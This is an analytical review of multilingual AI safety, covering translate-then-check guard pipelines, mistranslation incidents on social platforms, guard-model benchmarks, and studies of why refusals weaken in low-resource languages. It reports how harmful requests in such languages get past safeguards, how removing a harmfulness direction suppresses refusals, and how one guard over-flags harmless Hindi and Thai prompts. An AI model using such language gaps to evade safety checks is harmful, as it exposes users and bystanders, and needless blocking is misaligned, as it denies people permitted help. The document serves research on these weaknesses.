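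A language with poor translation is often one that the answering model also understands poorly, which reduces the number of harmful answers. If m is only 0.2, the 111 harmful answers fall to 25. The danger of a pivot for checking therefore comes more from a translator that understands less than the answering model does than from bad translation as such. The worst combination is a small, cheap translator in front of a strong multilingual model. A developer who upgrades the answering model but not the translator can therefore make the system less safe, unless the new model is also better at refusing in that language.

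Content moderation is an extreme case of the pivot for checking. People, rather than a model, receive the post. They read it in their own language, understand it completely, and can't be counted on to reject it if it is harmful.

The ranking reverses for pleas for help. When a system uses the English pivot to answer users, someone who writes in Gulf Arabic that she wants to commit suicide may receive condolences for the death of her father. Another tweet described going two days without food or appetite. Google Translate changed "I" to "he", so a chatbot working from the English would give advice about somebody else. For most questions, a garbled translation in this design leaves the user without a useful answer, but someone in danger may get no other response.

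In a pivot for checking, the answering model receives her original words and may recognise the plea even though the guard did not. That helps only if the system lets the model respond. A system that offers a crisis line only when the guard flags the message won't offer one here. If the translation has added a threat, as in "I want to die and kill you", the guard may block the message before the model can reply.

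When a system answers through an English pivot, translating the reply can also add harm. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) translated more than 472,000 English sentences about different kinds of people into 164 languages. An automatic check found added toxicity in 0% to 5% of the translations, depending on the language, and the highest rates were mostly in low-resource languages. Toxicity tended to appear where the translation model had relied little on the source sentence, a sign of hallucination. Translation models have improved since 2022, but a rate near the top of that range would be alarming for replies to people in distress.

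### Three incidents on social platforms

Facebook and Instagram have shown users mistranslations of both kinds. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (August 2018) described a Burmese post that called for killing every "kalar" in the country. The word is a slur for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, some 700,000 of whom had recently fled Myanmar. Facebook's translate feature rendered the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

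The rainbow sentence shows the kind of English text an English-pivot safeguard would have had to work with. It doesn't show that such a safeguard failed, because Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech. Facebook's human review had a similar dependence on English. Before 2015, most of the people who reviewed Burmese content for the company spoke English, and a consultant who passed on reports from Myanmar's government recalled having to translate the posts for Facebook. The company switched off Burmese translation on August 28, 2018, and said that it would stay off until the quality improved, according to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts* (2018). Readers then no longer saw the false English, but the change didn't help detect the posts themselves.

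The 2017 arrest of a Palestinian construction worker is closer to a pivot for checking, because police used a translation to judge whether a post was dangerous. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that he had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police confirmed only that they had detained a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false (*Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, 2017).

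No Arabic-speaking officer had reportedly read the post before the arrest, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. The bulldozer in the photograph made the false translation more believable, because attackers had used bulldozers before. Facebook apologised but did not explain the error. It said it had taken steps to address "this particular issue", which suggests a correction to one phrase. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), from the linguistics blog Language Log, suspected that the greeting was a colloquial form that the translator had rarely seen and had confused with a similar-looking verb for slaughtering or hurting.

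Instagram's error in October 2023 also added harm, but misspelling or rare words seem unlikely to explain it. A user tested a profile containing the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Anyone who clicked "see translation" read that "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed the problem.

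404 Media reported that the Arabic phrase translated correctly on its own and that "terrorist" appeared only when users added "Palestinian". Six days later, Meta still hadn't explained why. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that the translator had picked up the association from text on the internet. If he is right, translation errors that add harm are no more random than those that remove it, and p in the false-alarm formula would be much higher for people who mention that they are Palestinian than for other Arabic writers.

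## Is it better to translate first or to judge the original text?

Whether it is better to translate first depends mainly on what tools the developer has for judging the original text. In the broadest comparison on text written by people, translating into English and using an English classifier usually worked better than using a classifier that read the original but was trained on a different kind of text. Translation performed about as well as classifiers trained on closely matching text in the same language. Few low-resource languages have such a closely matched classifier, and the comparison is least reliable for low-resource languages.

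### Posts that people wrote and labelled

Bell and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten toxicity datasets in 17 languages. People wrote all the posts and comments and labeled which ones were toxic. The test sets range from 500 items in Hebrew to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese. The team built 27 pipelines from nine toxicity classifiers and five translation systems: NLLB-200, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, and Llama 3.1 8B with and without extra training in translation.

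Some of the classifiers given the original text were trained on the same dataset the test items came from. Others were trained on different data, such as French social media posts for a classifier tested on French video comments. The table shows the best AUC each approach reached, starting with the language that has the least text on the web.

| Language | Original text, different training data | Translate-classify | Original text, matching training data |
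|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 | – |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Arabic (Levantine) | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
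| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Translation beat the classifiers with different training data in 13 of 16 languages. Four of those wins mean little, because in Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam and Tamil both approaches had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Both also scored below chance in Hebrew and Hindi. In the other ten languages, at least one approach did better than chance. Translation won in all of these except Levantine Arabic, and in Ukrainian it raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85.

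The scores below 0.5 are odd, since a classifier that learned nothing useful would score close to 0.5 on thousands of comments. All five Indian languages come from one dataset, so the problem may lie in how its labels relate to what these classifiers count as toxic, not in the languages. For example, if someone accidentally swapped the labels, correcting them would change each AUC in the table to 1 minus its value and turn the four wins into losses.

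Translation also had an advantage in the Thai comparison, because the table shows the best of about 20 combinations of five translators and four classifiers that accept English, whereas only one classifier could read Thai. To reduce this advantage, Bell and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same multilingual classifier for the original and translated text, so that they chose only the translator. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

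Translation did less well against classifiers with matching training data, beating them in only three of seven languages. It tied to two decimal places in French and Italian and was 0.01 behind in Spanish, so Russian was its only clear loss. Coming this close to a purpose-built classifier is a good result for a developer with no labelled data.

Amharic is the only low-resource language among the seven, and it showed the largest advantage for translating first over judging the original text. This result is hard to trust because the translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, and Amharic has less web text than any other language in the study. An AUC of 0.99 would be remarkable even for German. The result is based on about 1,500 items and is worth replicating before developers rely on it.

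The results in French, Italian, Spanish and Turkish were strong because the English classifier that did best had already learned something close to the definition of toxicity behind the test labels. The test sets come from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that has published several collections of toxic comments, and the classifier was also trained on Jigsaw comments. A company with a different policy, or with users who write differently, should expect weaker results.

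### Where translation helps most

To see what makes translation worthwhile, Bell and colleagues fixed the classifiers. An English classifier called toxic-bert judged the translations, and a multilingual classifier covering 102 languages judged the originals. They measured the benefit of translation as the difference in AUC:

benefit = AUC(translate-classify) − AUC(original text)

The benefit grew with the amount of web text in the language, with all four translators. It also grew with translation quality, as predicted by a program that doesn't need a reference translation. NLLB-200 was more sensitive to both than the general language models.

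This is what we would expect if translation errors reduce recall, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the charts. The quality chart covers only seven languages, and its scores come from the clean sentences in BOUQuET rather than the toxic posts. The languages with the least web text are mostly the five Indian ones from the dataset where almost nothing worked. If that dataset is faulty, much of the trend at the low end disappears. If the trend is real, the English pivot helps most in languages that already have plenty of data, and Bell and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between languages.

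Translation appears to help least in low-resource languages, but another of their findings seems to contradict this. In six of seven lower-resource languages, translating the text and then running toxic-bert on it beat a language-model judge, Llama 3.1 8B prompted to answer "toxic" or "not toxic".

The two results use different baselines. The benefit of translating first is the pipeline's score minus the baseline's, so it can grow because the baseline gets worse. For example, a translate-classify pipeline might score 90 in a high-resource language and 70 in a low-resource one. If a conventional multilingual classifier falls from 75 to 65, the benefit of translation shrinks from 15 points to 5. If a language-model judge falls from 88 to 50, the benefit grows from 2 points to 20. In the actual results, at least part of the judge's difficulty was in reading the language, because giving it an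 English translation also improved its results in six of the seven languages.

Beating the judge is still weak evidence that the pipeline would protect anyone. The judge gives a label but no score to rank by, so the team had to compare accuracy (the share of correct verdicts) instead of AUC. The seven languages appear to be Amharic, Hebrew and the five Indian ones. In all but Amharic, even the best translate-classify pipeline had an AUC below 0.5. A classifier that weak can still be fairly accurate by flagging almost nothing. If 60 of 100 comments are harmless, a classifier that never flags anything is 60% accurate but has a recall of zero.

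The models were also small or are now old. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and larger recent models probably handle Kannada or Hebrew much better. Llama also sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. However, none of the English classifiers were trained on machine-translated text, and Bell and colleagues expect that such training would improve the pivot's results.

Because their datasets also differ in source and in what annotators were asked to label (hate speech in some, general toxicity in others), they treat the results as a general trend and don't draw conclusions about any one language. The tests also concern abusive posts, while a chatbot's guard model mostly has to recognise requests for dangerous help, which can be polite.

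### X-Guard in 132 languages

X-Guard, the content moderation system by Upadhayay and Behzadan, was built to judge what people ask chatbots and what chatbots reply. A detector checks the language of each message. English text goes straight to the safety evaluator, and everything else goes through a translator first. The evaluator writes an assessment of at least three sentences, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names the kind of harm. The system has 3.7 billion parameters, with well under a billion in the translator.

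The translator is a version of mBART-50, a model that could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that mBART-50 had been trained on little harmful text and might not recognise it in other languages. They used Google Cloud Translation to translate about 39,000 model responses, many of them harmful, into 132 languages, then trained mBART on a million of the resulting pairs to translate the responses back into English.

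The evaluator is a three-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 100,000 texts that other models had labelled. A text counted as unsafe if at least two of those models labelled it unsafe. The evaluator was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels and categories.

On 500 English texts, X-Guard was right 97.2% of the time. On machine translations of the same texts into 132 languages, its accuracy was 70.4%. For a sense of scale, suppose half of the texts are harmful and an unusable translation leaves the evaluator guessing. If s is the share of usable translations, then

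0.972s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.704

and s is about 0.43. The fall is as large as if more than half of the translations had told the evaluator nothing. In practice many were probably just degraded, and the average hides large differences between languages.

The translation scores make this plausible. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and chrF works like chrF++ but compares only character sequences. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits per 100 reference words needed to turn the translation into the reference, so lower is better.

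| Measure | Languages mBART-50 already supported: before and after fine-tuning | New languages: before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22.6 → 39.7 | 3.6 → 19.1 |
| chrF | 40.1 → 56.6 | 15.0 → 39.2 |
| TER | 416 → 373 | 1,206 → 343 |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but BLEU for the new languages is still about half of what it is for the supported ones. Edit rates are very high in both groups. A TER of 343 means more than three edits for every word of the reference, which can happen only if the output is much longer than the reference. Translation models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit, which leaves an evaluator little to judge. A few such outputs could produce these averages.

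Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low safety scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They suspect they spread too little training data over too many languages, and they suggest separate translators for individual languages. Because their translator learned from Google's output, they also expect it to miss native slang and culture-specific harm. They describe the system as a proof of concept.

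X-Guard's tests include one direct comparison with a guard that classifies the original text, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which supports English and seven other well-resourced languages. X-Guard beat it in English, 97.2% to 92.4%, and neither was consistently ahead in the other seven. The test probably favoured X-Guard, since the same kind of jury had labelled both its training texts and the test. Even so, a pivot system with less than half the parameters roughly matched Llama Guard 3 in languages that translate well. The comparison can't show how the two would compare in the other 125 languages, where X-Guard's translator is weakest and Llama Guard 3 has no official support.

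### The same messages read both ways

The cleanest way to compare the two approaches is to give one guard model the original messages and then their English translations. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) report figures that allow this comparison, although they ran the test for another reason. CREST is a guard model that reads original text in 100 languages but was trained on only 13. Bansal and Mishra grouped the 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, then trained CREST on one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster and relied on it to generalize to the rest.

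Most of their results are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CREST was tested on IndicSafe, a dataset with region-specific safety labels in Indian languages. Most rival guards could not read these languages, so the rivals received English translations, and CREST was also tested on those. The larger version of CREST scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on the translations. The smaller version improved similarly, from 80.5 to 83.7.

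Two other guards did even better on the translations, with scores of 88.1 for WalledGuard, which covers only English, and 91.4 for the larger PolyGuard model. But Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2 and the small DuoGuard 76.3, so the choice of English guard mattered more than the choice between translation and original. For these languages, a developer with a good English guard would apparently get worse results by switching to a weaker one that reads the original. The result depends on the translator, though, and translations prepared in advance for a benchmark may be better than those a live service can produce.

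CREST's main attraction is that its scores barely fall in languages it never trained on. Over six benchmarks, the larger version averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. This 1.5-point drop can't be compared with X-Guard's 27-point drop because the two figures come from different tests and measures.

An F1 score can also make a guard that flags too much look better than it is. If half of the test items are harmful, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 67. On JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, the larger CREST scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai. The Hausa and Thai scores are little better than the 67 it would have got by flagging every request. Its averages are high in large part because they include benchmarks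 where nearly any flag is correct.

### Guards for the original text on a shared benchmark

PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that accompanies *PolyGuard*, can be used to compare several guards that classify the original text. Only a few of its 17 languages, such as Hindi and Thai, could be considered short of safety data, and none is African. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, uses the same test to evaluate a guard trained in 46 languages. The table shows how well each guard detected harmful prompts.

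| Guard | Parameters | F1 on PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 68.0 |
| PolyGuard, smallest | 0.5 billion | 83.8 |
| PolyGuard, Ministral version | 8 billion | 86.0 |
| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 7 billion | 87.1 |
| HaloGuard, small | 0.8 billion | 86.1 |
| HaloGuard, large | 4 billion | 88.0 |

Llama Guard 3 is at a disadvantage because it officially supports only eight of the languages. Differences of a point among the other models may not be real. PolyGuard's figures are F1 scores for the harmful class, while *HaloGuard 1.0* labels its own "macro-F1", which usually means an average of several F1 scores. Neither paper ran a translate-classify pipeline on this test, so the table can't show whether a pivot would do better or worse.

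On six translated benchmarks, the larger version of CREST also scored about the same as the smallest PolyGuard model, which has about as many parameters. CREST was ahead in German, Italian and Portuguese and behind in French and Spanish, by a point or less in each. It had not been trained on French, Italian or Portuguese, so learning from related languages worked about as well here as training on the language itself.

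HaloGuard has a serious problem with harmless prompts that its F1 scores don't show. Its makers break down its errors on PolyGuardPrompts by language group. The "Indic" and "Southeast Asian" groups seem to contain only Hindi and only Thai, respectively, since the benchmark has no other languages from those regions and the overall averages are consistent with this.

| Language or group | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, small / large model | Harmful prompts missed, small / large model |
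|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 16.1% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| European languages | 16.2% / 12.7% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% / 17.6% | 1.4% / 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% / 17.8% | 2.0% / 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% / 60.7% | 5.8% / 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% / 52.6% | 8.7% / 12.0% |

A guard that blocks two-thirds of harmless Hindi prompts is close to unusable, even if it misses few harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the false alarms partly to a shortage of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian training data. But it also reports that harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where false alarms are only slightly more common than in English. The cause is therefore unclear. Still, the figures show that removing translation at the time of use doesn't by itself bring a language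 up to the English standard.

PolyGuard has the opposite problem with ordinary Thai. Its Qwen version had a recall of only 46% on toxic tweets from the Thai collection that Bell and colleagues used, even though Thai is one of its 17 languages. The best translate-classify pipeline for these tweets had an AUC of 0.67. Recall and AUC aren't directly comparable, but neither system would catch Thai abuse reliably.

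### Translation before training

These guards don't translate messages, but they still depend on translation. In PolyGuard's training data, 1.47 million of 1.91 million examples are machine translations of English ones. CREST's non-English training data are all machine-translated, and translations make up about 63% of HaloGuard's. If a translation system lacks the Yoruba word for a drug, a pivot fails to recognise a message that uses it, and a guard trained on that system's output never learns it. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits their scores outside English.

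Translating training data has advantages over translating live messages. A live safeguard has to translate every message quickly and cheaply, but a developer pays to translate each training example only once. HaloGuard's developers could therefore afford to use models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which they instructed to keep slang and tone. Developers can also discard bad translations from a training set, which isn't an option for a live service because it has to do something with every message.

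Occasional translation mistakes also matter less in training, because one bad example among a million has little effect on what a classifier learns, whereas mistranslating a message that is being judged leads directly to a wrong verdict. The PolyGuard paper reports that removing low-quality translations from the training data brought no consistent improvement. On some tests, it made one version of the model better and the other worse. The paper suggests that poor translations may even have helped with the poorly written text in some benchmarks.

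Translation seems good enough for PolyGuard's languages. Raters in the 16 languages other than English gave sample translations an average score of 81 out of 100, and their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful almost always matched the verdict on the English source. A more noticeable weakness is that translated prompts differ from what people write. On a group of mostly human-written safety and toxicity tests, the Ministral version had an average recall of 86% when trained only on real conversations with chatbots and 77% when trained only on translations. On PolyGuardPrompts, which is itself translated, training on translations worked better, with an F1 of 84 compared with 63 for real conversations.

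Automated checks of translation quality are less reliable in languages with less data. HaloGuard used a language model to check whether each translated harmful prompt still made the same request. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. HaloGuard therefore dropped this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and kept only the filters for refusals and for runaway repetition, which had affected over 27% of one translator's output in Yoruba. Neither filter would detect a fluent translation that had lost the harmful part of the request, so such errors could remain in the training data for these three languages, where they are most likely.

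Creating Yoruba training data also means translating English into Yoruba, which is harder than the Yoruba-to-English translation a pivot needs. PolyGuard's good results in Spanish or Czech are therefore a poor guide to how well a guard trained on translated data would work in Yoruba. The case for the pivot is stronger when machine translation from a language into English is passable but translation into that language is not.

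CREST offers a way around this, because it needs translations only into languages that machine translation handles reasonably well. In one experiment, Bansal and Mishra trained separate guards on Hindi and on Sindhi, which has far less data, and tested both in 15 languages of the same cluster. The guard trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 and the one trained on Sindhi 78.0. Even in Sindhi, the Hindi guard was slightly ahead, with 86.1 against 85.6. The test items were also machine translations, so these scores may not hold for what Sindhi speakers write. But if they do, a developer is better off training on a well-resourced relative than on poor translations into the language itself, provided that the multilingual model was trained on enough text in that language to connect the two.

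## How much of the safety gap between languages does translation quality explain?

In the largest study of this question, translation quality explained very little of the safety gap between languages, although nearly all the translations that people checked were good. The safety gap is the difference in how often a language model gives unsafe answers to the same requests in different languages. It exists even in systems without a pivot, where the model reads the original text. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a finding that harmful prompts to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

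Researchers usually measure the gap by translating English test prompts, so bad translations alone could produce one. Models might also behave differently in other languages even when the translation is perfect. In that case, better prompt translations would not close the gap, but giving the model an English translation instead of the original text might.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. The prompts came from MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 requests in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million answers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each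 one was safe.

### Separating the prompt from the language

A failure rate can't show whether the model was weak, the prompt was hard or the language was difficult. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here each configuration is a student, and a safe answer counts as correct. The chance of a safe answer is

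P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The multiplier α describes how sharply the prompt distinguishes robust models from weak ones. The table explains the other terms, with made-up values for one prompt in English and Swahili.

| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model is in general | 2.5 | 2.5 |
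| δ | How much more robust this model is in this language than in English | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the prompt is in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | How much harder the language is for all models | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict | 0 | 2.0 |

If α is 1, the model answers the English prompt safely 88% of the time. The two language terms, δ and γ, lower this to 82% in Swahili, and τ lowers it further to 38%. Most of the fall therefore comes from something specific to this prompt in Swahili, which could be a bad translation or an idea that is unfamiliar to Swahili speakers.

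Since γ and τ always appear as a sum, the answers alone can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also assumed τ was near zero for most other prompts unless the data strongly suggested otherwise.

### What the one per cent leaves out

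Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Within each language, better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the average correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variance in τ. Native speakers also rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated even more weakly with τ (−0.010). On XSafety, a second benchmark whose makers used Google Translate, the correlation was about −0.02.

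This 1% refers to differences between prompts in the same language, so it doesn't show how much translation contributes to the difference between, for example, Italian and Javanese. If every Javanese translation were slightly worse than its Italian counterpart, the method would mostly attribute the effect to language difficulty (γ), not to τ. The method also works poorly when many prompts get harder at once. In a simulation where half the prompts were harder outside English, it picked worse anchors than random selection.

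The correlation is also small because few of the translations were bad. Native speakers gave 89% of them a 4 or 5. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are badly translated and have the ten largest gaps, and the other 990 are all translated equally well. The rank correlation that Zhang and colleagues used would be only −0.17, and translation quality would explain 3% of the variance, even though bad translation caused all ten of the largest gaps.

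Translations rated 1 or 2 had a mean τ of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for those rated 4 or 5. In the Swahili example, using these values instead of a τ of 2 would give safe answers 71% and 80% of the time, respectively.

A few prompts account for most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations among the 40 prompts rated 1 or 2, and these six make up about 88% of the 40 prompts' total τ. For example, the Bengali version of a request about hot-wiring a car asks about warming it up, and another Bengali translation renders illegal drugs as medicine. The other 34 prompts have an average τ of about 0.08, which is lower than the average for good translations, so most of the bad translations did no detectable damage.

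Even the largest gap may not be entirely due to translation. The hot-wiring request had a τ above 5 in seven languages, including Thai, whose version is not among the six severe mistranslations. But the Thai version may also have lost the hot-wiring, since the instructions for raters allowed a score of 3 for such a translation. This request also accounts for about two-thirds of the total τ for theft among the 100 largest gaps, which weakens the finding that gaps are largest for physical harms, with theft at the top.

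Some prompts had extreme safety gaps between languages despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these prompts and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a Bengali request for an American's Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. The reverse could happen with an English pivot. A request for someone's number in a local identity scheme might translate perfectly into English, but a guard model might still classify it as harmless if its training data didn't cover the scheme.

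### Why the result doesn't carry over to a pivot

The study measured the quality of translations from English into other languages, whereas a pivot translates users' messages into English. The study's translations were also prepared in advance and were mostly good, while a live pivot has to translate messages as they arrive, including slang and misspellings. A translation error in the study changes the answering model's input, but in a pivot used for checking, it changes only the guard model's input.

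Few of the ten languages have truly poor translation. Swahili, Javanese and Bengali have the least data, and Collis and colleagues found Swahili fairly easy to support. Native speakers rated none of the Swahili or Javanese translations, so the results for those two languages rely on automatic scores, which may not be reliable for them. The study therefore can't show what happens in a language where 40% of messages lose their harmful meaning in translation.

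It does show that good translation of the test prompts isn't enough to make models equally safe in every language. Although most of the translations were good, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, even after allowing for the general difficulty of each language. The share was between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in languages with less data, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on another.

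### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. When each model is counted once, at its standard setting, English was the least safe for six of 16. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time across all languages, so its higher rate in English involves few answers. Grok's difference is substantial, with unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts but only 12.3% of Bengali ones.

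A model can appear safe in a language because it doesn't understand what the user wants. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found this in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that had to use retrieved web pages. The models recovered 99.2% of the users' goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. They gave harmful answers less often in those languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%), but not because they refused more. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers in English, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages.

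Zhang and colleagues checked whether this explained Grok's results. GPT-4.1-mini classified only 2.2% of Grok's answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as failures to understand the language. With those answers excluded, Grok still gave unsafe answers 22.3% of the time in English and between 12.5% and 16.1% of the time in the other three languages. The check counted any answer that engaged with the content as understanding, so it may have missed subtle misreadings, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

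The reversal is a problem when the pivot is used for answering, but not when it is used for checking. Translating a Bengali message into English for the model to answer could move it into the language in which the model is least likely to refuse.

### Models that recognise harm but don't refuse

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue that when a model answers a harmful request in a language such as Amharic, it has recognised the harm but not refused, rather than failed to recognise it. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource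 languages.

To look for signs of recognition, Aziz and colleagues used activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged a model's activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "harmfulness direction", v. For a prompt with activations h, the harmfulness score is the dot product

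s = h · v

This direction helps cause refusals. When the researchers removed it from the activations at the right layer, refusals of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in one model and to below 15% in the other two.

In the low-resource languages, most harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. Across the 23 languages, the AUC was mostly above 0.85. But harmful prompts scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range where the model usually refuses. A guard model with a threshold set on English text can fail in the same way.

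Aziz and colleagues then trained a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the activations, and added the harmfulness direction when it flagged a prompt. After they calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This closed about half of the gap with high-resource languages. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the harmful prompts that the model still failed to refuse, so adding the direction did not always produce a refusal.

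The harmful and harmless prompts come from different English datasets, so the score may partly reflect differences in subject or style. However, the best classifier for Gemma-2-9B also worked well on two other benchmarks, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. Bad translation is also unlikely to explain most of the missing refusals. If translation had removed the harm from most prompts, the scores could not have separated them so well from the harmless ones.

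### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

The evidence is less clear for languages with even less data. Other researchers had found that a refusal direction computed in one language could control refusals in others, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language they covered. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested three more on Qwen2.5-14B. The last column of the table gives the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separate into two groups. A score of 1 means complete separation, and 0 means that the groups overlap.

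| Language | Harmful requests the model didn't refuse | Same, after adding the English refusal direction | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

Adding the English refusal direction restored nearly all refusals in Belarusian and about half in Bashkir and Tajik. This shows that the English direction can trigger refusals in these languages, but it doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The low separation scores suggest that recognition was weak in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts also had no reliable effect, even in their own language, whereas the Belarusian direction worked in most of the languages.

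Ivanova tested one model with machine-translated prompts. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without help from native speakers, and was least confident about Bashkir. Some prompts may have lost their harmful meaning in translation, in which case the model was right to answer. She also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so the 92.0% compliance rate for Tajik may include many useless answers.

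### Understanding or confusion in African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reduced the problem of bad translation in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Native speakers corrected Google translations of harmful English questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then wrote versions that sounded more natural in each culture. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured how much of the English refusal signal remained in each language:

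signal retained = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is the average activation for harmful prompts in a language minus the average for harmless ones. Identical signals would give 100%, and unrelated ones 0%. The result was between about −8% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and about 27% for Swahili in Llama 3.1.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. As evidence, they cite the similarity (0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is the maximum) between the signals for the literal and natural-sounding versions. However, both versions are in the same language and share much of their wording, so a model that understood neither could still represent them similarly.

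The choice of harmless prompts is a bigger weakness. The English prompts came from a safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other languages from general instruction datasets. The signals therefore include differences in subject and style unrelated to harm. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same set of prompts in every language and found a usable harm signal in Swahili and Amharic in two of the same models.

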